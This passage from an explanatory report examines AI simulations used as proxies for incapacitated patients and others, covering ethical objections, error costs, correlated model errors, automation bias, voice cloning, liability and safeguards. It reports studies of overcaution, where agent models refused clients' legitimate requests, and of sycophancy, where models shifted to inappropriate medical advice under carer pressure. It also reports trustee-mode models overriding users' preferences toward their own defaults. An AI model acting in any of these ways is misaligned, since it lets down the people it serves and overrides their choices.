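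Annoni's objection is strongest when the person can still choose. If Priya lets a simulation reject her proposal, Martin, the chief executive of the garden centres, loses a decision that was his to make, even if he would have rejected it too. Earp's reply is strongest in Ruth's situation. She left no instructions and can't answer, so either placing the tube or withholding it would be a decision she didn't make.

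### Preferences about who decides

People also care about how others reach a decision for them. *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences* (Mainz, 2022) describes a hypothetical patient, Adam, who has had a severe brain haemorrhage. Adam wouldn't want life support, but he never told anyone. He also feels strongly that his estranged mother should have no say, yet she is the only relative who guesses his wish correctly. If the doctors exclude her, as he would want, the others will keep him on life support against his wishes. A predictor could get the treatment right, but Adam might object to its use as well.

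Mainz sees no principled reason to put patients' preferences about their treatment ahead of their preferences about how it is chosen, though he acknowledges a study suggesting that most patients care more about the treatment. In the survey of 1,169 people described earlier, most of those who favoured a predictor wanted their families to receive its prediction, and only 7 per cent of all respondents wanted doctors to follow it if the family objected.

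Ruth's son could also ask a perfect simulation whether she would want it to decide, and if the answer was no, he would have a good reason to ignore its advice about the tube. But using a predictor to find out whether someone accepts predictors partly assumes that they do, and Mainz warns that this could lead to an endless regress. Asking people while they can still reply avoids the regress. Mainz adds that his objection applies to anyone who decides by predicting a patient's preferences, including relatives.

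### The wrong kind of evidence

A separate objection is to basing predictions about an individual on group statistics. Sharadin raised it against the PPP in 2018, using a puzzle from legal theory. A blue bus kills a man, and one company owns 99 per cent of the blue buses in town. A civil court normally needs only to find that the company was more likely than not responsible, yet many legal scholars think the 99 per cent figure shouldn't be enough on its own. It gives no information about how this company's drivers behaved. Similarly, if 95 per cent of women with Ruth's profile refuse feeding tubes, that figure would be the same whether or not she would refuse one.

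Perfect accuracy removes part of this worry. A method that gives everyone in a group the same answer can't be right about all of them unless they all agree, so a simulation that is always right must identify the exceptions. But it could do so from facts that Ruth would consider irrelevant. Suppose she would refuse because of her aunt May's eight months in bed, but the simulation correctly infers her refusal from her birthplace and her taste in films. The doctors would then do what she wanted for a reason she wouldn't recognise as her own.

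Defenders of the PPP reply that using a patient's birthplace as a clue to her choice doesn't imply that it caused the choice or that she couldn't have chosen otherwise. They also distinguish the hospital from the court, where the company is presumed not liable and the statistic has to overcome that presumption. With many treatments there is no such presumption, and for a patient with no relatives and no record, statistics may be the only evidence. Earp and colleagues add that a family can respect a grandfather's wishes about treatment in a coma without understanding his reasons.

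Marchegiani argues that the P4 escapes the objection only if the patient's own words bear on the decision. Ruth's emails don't mention tubes, so the P4's prediction for her might be right for much the same reasons as a PPP's. Because real predictors are sometimes wrong, reasons also help relatives notice when a patient is an exception, a use they would not have if the predictor were perfect.

### Should a proxy copy a person's mistakes?

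Even a perfect simulation has to match Ruth in a particular state of knowledge. She might give one answer immediately and another after a doctor explained the odds.

*Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* (Meier, Vilpert and colleagues, 2023) examined how much such knowledge matters. Of the 1,469 older Swiss adults surveyed, 65.2 per cent wanted resuscitation, but only 9.3 per cent judged the odds of survival correctly. The true figure for a 70-year-old outside hospital is below 8 per cent, and respondents only had to pick the lowest of four ranges, 0 to 25 per cent, to be correct.

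The 18-point gap in refusals between people who chose correctly and the others is adjusted for age, education, health and other characteristics. It came mostly from people who were far too optimistic. People who put survival above 50 per cent were 22 or 23 points less likely to refuse than those who chose the lowest range. People who chose 26 to 50 per cent were only 8 points less likely, and that difference could be due to chance.

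A survey like this can't prove that the mistaken belief caused the choice, because people who badly want to live may also be more hopeful about survival. Meier and colleagues cite earlier studies that avoid this problem. In those studies, staff told patients the odds before asking whether they wanted CPR, and most declined. The Swiss question also didn't mention alternatives such as comfort care, so some people may have chosen CPR because they thought they would otherwise be abandoned.

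If the whole 18-point difference comes from knowledge, correcting everyone's belief would lower the share who want resuscitation by about 16 points (0.907 × 18), from 65 to 49 per cent. Roughly one in four of those who said yes would change their answer. A faithful simulation would answer yes for all of them, while a corrected one would have to predict which of them would change.

A simulation arguably predicts a patient's choice better if it corrects her factual mistakes. A competent patient would normally hear the odds from a doctor before choosing, so her choice would arguably have reflected what she learned. Researchers could test a corrected simulation by telling people the facts, asking them again, and comparing their answers with its predictions.

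But someone has to choose which facts to give the simulation. The survey of Swiss health professionals described earlier used only one clinical case, a 70-year-old. Writing for the Swiss Resuscitation Council in *Unrealistic expectations or hopeless actions*, Suppan and Burkart (2023) objected that it was too pessimistic. If a builder used that case to correct the simulation of a fit 58-year-old, the correction could introduce a new mistake. The answer would then depend partly on the builder's judgement, so it would no longer be only a prediction. Better knowledge doesn't produce agreement either. In *Misconceptions and do-not-resuscitate preferences of healthcare professionals commonly involved in cardiopulmonary resuscitations*, 57.2 per cent of the professionals estimated survival outside hospital to within five percentage points, but they still split almost evenly on whether they would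 want resuscitation themselves.

Earp and colleagues would correct the patient's fear of needles, which goes further than correcting facts. This makes their reply to Annoni harder to sustain, because a competent patient can refuse a drip out of fear and doctors have to accept that refusal. Using a P4 to overrule it may benefit her, but the P4's output then no longer represents her choice.

### Delegates and trustees

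Political theorists have long argued about a similar problem, whether a representative should be a delegate, who votes as the constituents would, or a trustee, who votes for whatever seems best for them. Edmund Burke defended the trustee in 1774, telling the voters of Bristol that "your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment". A simulation that repeats a person's mistaken choice of CPR is a delegate. If it corrects the mistake, it moves towards being a trustee, and if it decides what is good for the person, it has become one.

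In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested both roles with four language models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and a smaller version of each. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 fictional Americans, then had each model vote on policies on their behalf. Some policies were contested, such as raising the minimum wage, while others concerned five subjects on which experts largely agree, including vaccination and carbon emissions. They also recorded how each model voted without a biography, which they called its default.

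As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how well off the person would be after a "yes" and after a "no". In one version it gave each option a score from 0 to 100 for each of the next six five-year periods, and the researchers combined the scores as

U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅.

Here u₀ is the score for the first five years, u₅ is the score for the last five, and α sets how much the future counts, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as the present). The option with the higher total gets the vote. In an invented example, a fuel tax scores 40, 45, 60, 70, 75 and 80, and having no tax scores 60, 60, 55, 50, 50 and 50. With α at 1, the tax wins 370 to 325. With α at 0.5, it loses about 93 to 115.

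On the contested policies, a trustee that gave most weight to the long term voted more like the model's default than a delegate did. GPT-4o's agreement with its default rose from 63 per cent as a delegate to 83 per cent as a trustee, and agreement also rose for the other three models. Average support for more immigration across the four models rose from 59 to 92 per cent. The table shows how often votes on these policies matched the default for different groups.

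| Simulated voters | Delegate | Long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

The trustee overrode Republicans most, changing at least 43 of every 100 votes that the delegate would have cast for them. Among the income groups, it overrode the poorest most. A trustee could therefore override some people's preferences far more often than others', while supposedly acting in everyone's interest.

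On subjects where experts agree, the trustee usually moved towards the experts. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75 per cent to nearly 100. Fulay and colleagues see this as the benefit that comes with the bias. But every model's default agreed with the experts here, so a trustee that only moved towards its default would have produced the same result. To show that the trustee uses expert knowledge, researchers would need to test it on subjects where the model's default is wrong.

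The voters were also invented, so nobody could check whether a delegate had predicted them correctly or a trustee had served them well. The delegates may have exaggerated the differences between the parties, as simulations built from demographics tend to do. The models are now old. The larger ones showed bigger gaps between the two roles, but current models may not follow that trend.

The formula also poses a problem for anyone who wants a trustee to respect a person's own values, because how much the future matters is itself one of those values. With α at 1, a trustee for Ruth, who is 74, would give her welfare at 100 the same weight as her welfare next year, and she might reasonably disagree. Nadia's trustee could put 80 per cent of her savings in stocks because they tend to earn more over long periods, even if it knew that she would prefer 40.

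### When there is no choice to predict

The example so far assumes that there is a fact about what Ruth would have chosen and that the simulation predicts it correctly. Often there may be no such fact. Few people have already decided whether they would want a feeding tube. They decide by learning what a tube involves, talking to their families and thinking about it overnight. If Ruth had woken for a day, she might have refused the tube after talking to a blunt consultant, or agreed to try it for two weeks after talking to her son. Neither choice would have been a mistake, and her earlier life may not have determined which conversation she would have had.

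A builder could try to simulate the deliberation as well. The program might simulate 100 conversations between Ruth and a doctor and report that she refused the tube in 60. But that number would depend on how the builder had set up the doctor, and with a different doctor she might refuse in 40. A more accurate report would be that her choice was unsettled.

Earp and colleagues responded to the objection about unconfirmable answers by saying that surrogates face the same difficulty, and that reply applies here too. If there is no fact about what Ruth would have chosen, her son can't get it right any more than the program can.

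If Ruth never decided whether to accept a tube, there is no correct answer against which to judge the accuracy of her son or the simulation. Someone then has to decide for her. Her son can tell the doctors that he is doing so, and they can ask for his reasons. The simulation's answer, "No tube, thank you," sounds as though Ruth had already decided.

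## What does a wrong proxy decision cost, and who would notice it?

Suppose Ruth did have a settled view and the program got it wrong. Her doctors could then withhold a tube she would have wanted or place one she would have refused. Each counts as one error in an accuracy figure, but few people would think them equally bad.

### When fewer errors cost more

Let W be the harm of withholding treatment that a person wanted, and T the harm of giving treatment they didn't want. Both include whatever the person would mind, such as lost years, pain or indignity. The units don't matter, because only the ratio of W to T affects the decision. Let p be the probability that the person would refuse.

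Withholding is a mistake only if the person wanted the treatment, so it costs (1 − p) × W on average. Treating costs p × T. Withholding is therefore the better choice when (1 − p) × W is less than p × T, which works out as

p > W ÷ (W + T).

If wrongly withholding treatment is as bad as wrongly giving it, doctors should withhold treatment once the patient is more likely than not to refuse it. If wrongly withholding it is three times as bad, they should withhold it only when the probability of refusal is above 75 per cent.

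Suppose 65 of 100 patients whose hearts may stop want resuscitation, the same share as in the Swiss survey, and a proxy correctly identifies 80 per cent of those who want it and 80 per cent of those who don't.

| | Proxy answers "resuscitate" | Proxy answers "refuse" |
|---|---|---|
| 65 patients who want it | 52 | 13 |
| 35 patients who would refuse | 7 | 28 |

The proxy answers "refuse" for 41 of 100 patients, and 28 of those 41 would have refused. Its "refuse" answers are therefore right only 68 per cent of the time, even though it is 80 per cent accurate overall. Suppose doctors consider withholding resuscitation from a patient who wanted it three times as bad as resuscitating one who would have refused. They would need to be 75 per cent sure of a refusal before withholding it, so they should resuscitate whatever the proxy answers.

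| Policy | Errors per 100 patients | Average cost if W = 3 and T = 1 | Average cost if W = 1 and T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the proxy | 20 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Resuscitate everybody | 35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The 0.46 is 0.13 × 3 plus 0.07 × 1. Following the proxy causes far fewer errors, but too many of them are the more harmful kind. If both kinds are equally harmful, the result reverses and the proxy is clearly better.

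With these figures, the proxy is worth following only if W is less than about 2.15 times T. If W is three times T, the proxy would need to be right about 85 per cent of the time in both groups to be worth following. The Swiss predictor's best accuracy was 70.6 per cent. If that accuracy held in both groups, an answer of "refuse" would be right 56 per cent of the time and would be worth following only if W were less than about 1.3 times T.

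The 80 per cent and the cost ratios are invented for illustration, and some people would put T above W. Someone who dreads a long decline on machines more than death has a low threshold, and doctors who apply a high one will keep treating her against her wishes. So the doctors need to know which treatment she would choose and how bad she would consider each mistake, and a simulation would have to estimate both.

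A program that answers only "No tube" has applied a threshold that nobody chose. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) found hidden thresholds like this in emergency triage, the decision whether to send someone to hospital at once. The researchers asked language models how likely each fictional patient was to need emergency care and, in a separate query, what the patient should do. They compared the two answers to calculate how much more weight each model gave to avoiding a missed emergency than to avoiding an unnecessary trip. The ratio varied widely between models, and it changed within a single model depending on how much reasoning the model did.

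An earlier study found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, caught only 48 per cent of clear emergencies. Yamin and colleagues compared it with other models, which caught 94 to 100 per cent, although all the models they tested ranked patients well by risk. The researchers also told GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind the service, that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral. The share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50 per cent, without more false alarms. The researchers couldn't reproduce the service exactly, so this result explains its failures only in part.

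For Ruth, this suggests asking the simulation for a probability and letting people set the threshold. But most of the models gave poorly calibrated probabilities, so answers given a 75 per cent chance of being right weren't right three times in four. Yamin and colleagues corrected for this by using cases that doctors had already reviewed to choose each model's threshold, but no such cases exist for unconscious patients' wishes.

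### Wrong predictions and bad outcomes

A bad outcome doesn't show that a prediction was wrong. If Ruth died without the tube, that wouldn't prove the program had predicted her wishes incorrectly. Neither would her recovery with the tube, even if she was glad to be alive.

Nadia, the 58-year-old saver, wanted 40 per cent of her money in stocks, but her simulation chose 80 per cent. If stocks rise for ten years, she ends up richer than she would have with 40 per cent. The simulation still misjudged her, and she carried a risk she wouldn't have accepted. Her adviser might look at the profit and trust the simulation more.

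A reasonable decision can also rest on a prediction that turns out wrong. If the two possible errors are equally harmful, doctors should follow a prediction of "refuse" that is right 68 per cent of the time, even though about a third of those patients will lose treatment they wanted. The proxy is wrong about those patients, but the doctors make the best choice they can with the information they have.

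### Errors that cannot be undone

The U.S. Supreme Court let Missouri demand clear and convincing evidence of Nancy Cruzan's wishes before her tube feeding could be stopped. The majority argued that a mistaken decision to continue can still be corrected, because new evidence of the patient's wishes may emerge, medicine may advance or the law may change, whereas a mistaken withdrawal can't. It also described a standard of proof as a way of distributing the risk of error, which is what the threshold does. By demanding stronger evidence for withdrawal, Missouri treated the cost of wrongly withdrawing treatment (W) as larger than the cost of wrongly continuing it (T).

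Justice William Brennan wrote in dissent that, from the patient's point of view, "an erroneous decision in either direction is irrevocable." He argued that unwanted treatment prolongs a degraded existence and the family's suffering, and distorts how people will remember the patient. Stopping treatment later doesn't undo this harm. He also objected to calling continued treatment the status quo, because the patient would have died naturally from the accident without the state's interference.

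Brennan thought new evidence was unlikely to turn up, but within months Cruzan's former colleagues came forward with some. Cruzan had been unconscious for almost eight years when she died, which was the kind of harm Brennan had in mind.

Some decisions are more reversible than others. Doctors can remove Ruth's feeding tube after two weeks, but they can't attempt resuscitation a day late. Nadia can change her portfolio whenever she likes, but selling in a crash would lock in her losses. Leah, the injured worker from the legal example, can't reopen her settlement after signing it.

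### Errors that nobody sees

In the resuscitation example, 13 of the 41 patients whose proxy answered "refuse" wanted to be saved. If all 41 patients' hearts stop and the staff do nothing, they all die, and the hospital's records don't show which 13 wanted treatment. The opposite error is sometimes noticed, because a few of the seven people resuscitated against their wishes may survive and complain. A hospital that adjusted the proxy in response to complaints would therefore make it recommend refusal more often, and more people who wanted treatment would die without it.

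Feedback is one-sided outside medicine too. Martin, the chief executive of the garden centres, never hears about the good proposals that his simulation talked staff out of.

People also need feedback to learn how far to trust an adviser. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 difficult questions, mostly on physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. The researchers instructed the assistant to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation followed the always-right assistant 67 per cent of the time and the always-wrong one 21 per cent.

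Without that feedback, the always-wrong assistant still persuaded people 48 per cent of the time, and the always-right one did no better, at 38 per cent. Trust started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. The researchers chose questions that people find hard, so ordinary users may do better on familiar subjects. But the family of an unconscious patient consults the simulation only once or twice, while trust is still high, and never learns the correct answer.

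### Who bears the errors

The worked example assumed that the proxy was equally accurate for both groups. Simulations tend to lean towards common answers, so a more realistic proxy might be right about 90 per cent of the people who want resuscitation and only 61 per cent of those who would refuse it, which still gives an overall accuracy of 80 per cent. If W is three times T, this proxy's average harm is 0.33, compared with 0.46 for the proxy in the worked example, and slightly less than if everybody were resuscitated. Overall accuracy is therefore not enough to decide between using a proxy and resuscitating everybody.

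This proxy does less harm on average because most of its errors affect people with the less common wish. Almost four in ten people who would refuse resuscitation receive it anyway, while one in ten of those who want it go without. Unusual patients have the most to gain from a proxy that knows them, but they are also the most likely to get a decision that reflects what other people want. Every patient faces the same problem in new situations that the record doesn't cover.

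Simulations are also less accurate for some social groups, including people with less education and lower incomes. But even a proxy that is equally accurate for every group can harm some groups more. Suppose that in one community 80 per cent of people want resuscitation instead of 65. For every 100 of them, the same 80-per-cent-accurate proxy answers "refuse" for 16 people who would refuse and 16 who wouldn't, so its advice to withhold treatment is wrong half the time.

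Such differences between groups probably exist. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, which tell staff not to attempt CPR. It attributes this to cultural differences and historically rooted mistrust of medicine, and warns that a system trained on such records may reproduce or amplify the disparity.

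It is hard to say what a fair system should do with these records, because they don't show why a patient didn't sign a do-not-resuscitate order. If Black patients more often want resuscitation, a proxy that ignores this will let more of them die against their wishes. If some of them avoided signing only because they feared that doctors would then neglect them, a proxy that copies the pattern will give them treatment they didn't want.

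### One mistake repeated many times

Relatives also make mistakes. A son might assume his mother would want every possible treatment because he would, while another patient's daughter assumes the reverse. Across thousands of families, some of these errors lead to more treatment and others to less. But thousands of simulations that run on one base model can all err in the same direction. An update that makes the model slightly more likely to refuse treatment affects every patient at once.

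Shared errors also make second opinions less useful. If three advisers are each right 80 per cent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be right about 90 per cent of the time. If all three make the same mistakes, the majority will still be right only 80 per cent of the time, and the family gains nothing by consulting the second and third.

Using models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 33 per cent of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models,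 even when they came from different companies.

The team also simulated a job market in which each firm ranked the same applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been random and unrelated, only about 0.3 per cent would have got none. Some of the excluded applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so errors don't explain the whole difference.

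Models from different companies also make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers later became known. The paper suggests this is because the companies train on much of the same internet text and adjust their models in similar ways afterwards.

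Researchers call this monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalising the idea in 2021. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each user and still leave everyone worse off than less accurate but independent judges would. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that any finding of monoculture depends on how much agreement one would expect anyway. Some shared errors occur because the question is hard for every model, and estimates of monoculture can change drastically with the assumptions.

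That is a fair objection to the exact figures, but it doesn't help Ruth's son much. If three companies' simulations of his mother all answer "No tube", they may agree because her emails support that answer or because the models all give it by default. He can't tell which, and he can't work out from the figures or the objection how much to discount their agreement.

### Trusting the advice too much or too little

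A proxy's errors do harm only if people act on them, and doctors often act on bad advice from AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for the others. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

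Experience only partly protects people from following wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, the share fell from 82 per cent to 46.

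These doctors could have caught the mistakes by looking harder at the case or the image, but a simulation's answer about Ruth gives them nothing comparable to examine. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, reports that people defer more to a program when its output is harder to verify. It also reports that showing users the reasons for an answer doesn't consistently help, and sometimes makes them trust wrong answers more.

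In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants with access to wrong AI advice largely stopped admitting that they didn't know. They gave more answers and got fewer right, but felt more confident. In the Swiss survey, roughly 15 per cent of partners apparently didn't know whether the other wanted CPR. That admission is a useful warning, because doctors can then look for other evidence or fall back on a default. A partner who had consulted a simulation might have given a confident answer instead.

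Paying participants for correct answers made them rely on the advice less. High stakes may therefore make families more careful than people in experiments, though nobody can reward a relative for a correct answer when the patient can't speak to confirm it.

Other experiments show people ignoring good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 American doctors access to a language model. The median score was 76 per cent for doctors with access and 74 per cent for those without, a difference that chance could explain. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* points out that the model working alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The surrogates in the dilemma-training experiment also gained little from a program that performed much better than they did.

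Confidence may explain part of the contrast. A doctor with a diagnosis in mind, or a wife sure of her husband's wishes, already has an answer to compare with the program's, whereas someone facing an unfamiliar physics question doesn't. If so, families will follow a simulation most readily when they know least about the patient and are least able to spot an error. No experiment has tested this with simulations of patients.

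*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a method that reduced this problem among doctors. In the trial, 72 doctors received ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which contained serious errors. Those who also saw the model's usual accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other models, scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. Copying this for Ruth would be difficult, because no one has measured a simulation's usual accuracy on patients like her, and the three models that provide the ratings might share the simulation's mistakes.

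The person asking can also influence the program. Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, had language models act as doctors or vets advising someone who was caring for a child, an animal or an elderly parent. When the carer pressed for a worse option, models switched from appropriate to inappropriate advice more often than in a neutral conversation, by 10 to 51 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5 gave inappropriate advice in 7 per cent of cases on its first reply and had done so in 70 per cent by the fifth. In the cases about elderly people, it made little difference whether the patient or the adult child was pressing, and the models often didn't ask what the patient wanted.

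Those models were playing advisers, not patients. But if a simulated patient gives in as easily, a daughter who can't bear to lose her mother could keep asking until the simulation agrees to the tube, and she would then believe that her mother had agreed to it.

### A familiar voice

A simulation can speak its answer in a clone of the patient's voice. In *Digital Lyrebirds*, participants played a game in which they could entrust money to a partner. They trusted an AI partner significantly more when it spoke in a clone of their own voice. Telling them that the partner was an AI didn't measurably weaken the effect, and the effect was larger when the audio was clearer.

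Other people's voices had less effect in the two studies reported in *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (Kuch, van Lier and colleagues, 2026). An animated character spoke to 17 students in their lecturer's voice, and to 65 social media followers in the voice of someone they followed. Hardly any of the real person's perceived personality carried over to the character. Only the larger study measured trust, and the familiar voice made no significant difference to it. Listeners noticed the character's stiff face and small differences from the real voice. The clips lasted 14 and 43 seconds, and the researchers caution that the voice of a relative or close friend might work differently.

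A cloned voice seems to be very convincing when the listener has no reason to suspect one. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) staged scam calls among seven pairs of relatives or friends, using a cloned voice and a number the recipient trusted, and found the combination highly persuasive. Fourteen people are too few to show how common this would be. The participants thought such a scam would work best in a family emergency, when people, much like Ruth's son, have little time and badly want to help.

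He would know that the voice was artificial, just as Judge Lang knew the Pelkey video was artificial when he called it genuine. Nobody has tested whether people are more likely to follow a treatment decision when they hear it in a parent's cloned voice. How competent a program seems may matter more than how warm it sounds. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found that between 38 and 44 per cent of participants reversed a decision after talking to an AI, and that trust in the AI's competence was the only kind of trust that predicted a reversal. A simulation that mentions May and the beans would seem competent about Ruth, even if it were unreliable about feeding tubes.

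### Who is liable

No court appears to have ruled on harm caused by a simulation of a patient. The nearest rules concern carers, professionals, companies that use chatbots, and defective products.

The people who relied on the simulation's answer have some legal protection. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act protects those who treat or care for someone without capacity if they reasonably believe they are acting in that person's best interests, but it doesn't excuse negligence. Ruth's doctors would have trouble showing that their belief was reasonable if it rested on a program with an unknown error rate. Texas law protects an agent who decides in good faith under a medical power of attorney, so a son with that authority would probably be protected if he honestly believed a simulation that turned out to be wrong.

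Professionals can expect less sympathy. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing court rulings that ChatGPT had invented and then standing by them when questioned.

Institutions can't easily blame the program. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but in 2024 a British Columbia tribunal rejected this and ordered Air Canada to pay about 800 Canadian dollars. Under European Union rules, a firm that gives automated investment advice remains fully responsible for checking that an investment suits the client. Nadia's adviser would be in the same position under those rules.

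A hospital's liability for the two errors may not match how bad the patient thinks each one is. Courts have long awarded damages for wrongful death, but they are less willing to compensate people for being kept alive. Edward Winter, an 82-year-old in Ohio, had asked not to be resuscitated, but a nurse restarted his heart. He had a stroke afterward and lived for almost two more years. In 1996, the Ohio Supreme Court refused to award damages for that continued life. In 2016, however, Georgia's highest court denied immunity to a hospital and doctor who had put a 91-year-old woman on a ventilator against the instructions of her granddaughter, who was her agent. A hospital worried mainly about lawsuits may still set W higher than many of its patients would.

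The developer's liability is the least settled. A new EU directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for death or injury caused by a defect even if they weren't careless. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help Nadia. In the United States, a federal judge in Florida ruled in 2025 that a mother could pursue product liability claims over her son's suicide against Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters. The ruling didn't decide whether the company was at fault.

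Either kind of claim would be harder to make in Ruth's case. Her son assembled the simulation himself from her emails and a general model, and the model's developer could argue that it never offered the model for treatment decisions. To show that the program's mistake caused Ruth's death, her daughter would also need evidence that Ruth would have accepted the tube, and everyone turned to a simulation because they lacked that evidence.

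## Under what conditions could such a proxy be used responsibly?

The best precautions required Ruth's participation, so they were no longer possible by the time her son opened the program. He could still take others, such as asking for sources or writing down his own view first. All of these safeguards have drawbacks, and the evidence for most of them comes from related fields, since hardly anyone has tested them on simulated patients.

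### While the person can still take part

A signed consent form would specify which material the program may use, which decisions it may inform, who may consult it and how much weight its answer carries. Without one, other people decide these things, possibly including someone like the estranged mother Adam wanted kept out. Many people would probably use the form to limit the program, since few respondents in the survey described earlier wanted a prediction to override their family. But a strict consent rule, like the British bill, would exclude patients who never planned ahead.

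Consent can become outdated, so the form needs an expiry date. Sim and colleagues note that advance care planning is meant to be a continuing conversation, but people often fill in a form once and never return to it. Many don't know they can change it. An expiry date would prompt them to review their answers, but the form could expire a week before a stroke. The family should then still see the old answers, marked as out of date. No study shows how long the form should remain valid. Approval should also lapse when the developer replaces the base model, because any earlier tests were done on a different system.

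Those tests should use decisions the person has already made. The builder removes a decision and every later mention of it from the record, has the simulation predict it, and compares the prediction with what the person did. A second version, given only demographic facts, predicts the same decisions. This second version matters because, in the Columbia study, simulations given 14 demographic facts did almost as well as those given the full record. Real decisions are also a better test than hypothetical ones, because the interview simulations lost their advantage when real money was at stake.

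Few people, however, have made enough relevant decisions for a reliable test. A score of 16 out of 20 has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way, and reliably distinguishing a simulation that is 80 per cent accurate from a 65 per cent baseline takes roughly a hundred questions. Martin, the garden-centre chief executive, may have that many approvals and rejections on file, but Ruth may have made only two or three serious medical decisions. A test that short could expose a bad simulation of her but couldn't establish that one was good.

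### What the program may answer

A simulation must be able to answer "not enough evidence", because otherwise the base model will supply an answer even when the person's record doesn't support one. The system could give this reply automatically whenever the comparison suggested earlier, asking with and without the person's record, produces nearly the same answer. This avoids relying on the model's assessment of its own knowledge.

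Suppose a simulation is asked 100 questions. The record helps with 50 of them, and the simulation gets 45 of those right. It guesses on the other 50 and gets 25 right. If it answers every question, it is 70 per cent accurate. If it answers only the 50 that the record helps with, it is 90 per cent accurate but leaves half the questions unanswered.

Models can also become too ready to decline. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) tested 13 models as agents for a client who wanted certain facts kept from the other side. Three failed more than half of the tests, mostly because they refused the client's legitimate requests. A simulation with this fault would withhold answers that Ruth's record supports.

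When the program does answer, it should show the passages behind each claim, with their dates and recipients, as the retrieval tool does. Relatives can then catch evidence that the model has invented or misread, though they may also see messages that she meant to keep private. Even when the evidence supports the model's reasons, its conclusion can be wrong. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, trained small models to choose an option for a user and cite evidence for their reasons. After training, a version of Llama 3.1 scored 98.6 out of 100 for how well the evidence supported its reasons, but it chose the right option only 71.3 per cent of the time. The models had also learned to give fewer reasons, which accounts for part of the high score.

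The proxy should answer in the third person and in plain text. Doctors are less likely to mistake "nothing in Ruth's emails mentions feeding tubes" for her decision than "No tube, thank you". Funer and Hempeler describe an algorithm with this kind of wording, which tells users what percentage of people like them would choose CPR if the chance of surviving to leave hospital were above 30 per cent. Nobody has compared the two styles in treatment decisions, and the best evidence for neutral wording is the judge's reaction to the Pelkey video. Some families will miss the comfort of a familiar voice, and some will pay less attention to a percentage.

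### What the people around the bed should do

Relatives and doctors should write down their own views before they see the simulation's output. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that people followed wrong AI suggestions less often when the software made them think first, such as by giving their own answer. Participants disliked the designs that worked best. Writing views down first also records when someone doesn't know, which people tend to admit less often after seeing AI advice. However, people may then defend what they wrote. If they ignore a good predictor, as surrogates often did in the dilemma-training experiment, this safeguard could make decisions worse.

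The hospital should keep a record of the question, the exact output, the model version, everyone's initial views and the final decision. A single case may never show whether the simulation was right, but a reviewer looking at hundreds of cases could notice that predicted refusals jumped after an update, or that staff never overruled the simulation. Patients who recover could add whether they think it was right. The records would contain intimate material, and lawyers could demand them after a death, which gives hospitals a reason not to keep them.

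### Ruth's case with every safeguard

Suppose Ruth had set up the program herself at 73 and let it use her emails and the interview, but not her letters to her late husband. It could inform only decisions about life-sustaining treatment. Her son and daughter could both consult it, her permission would expire after two years, and the people at her bedside would make the decision.

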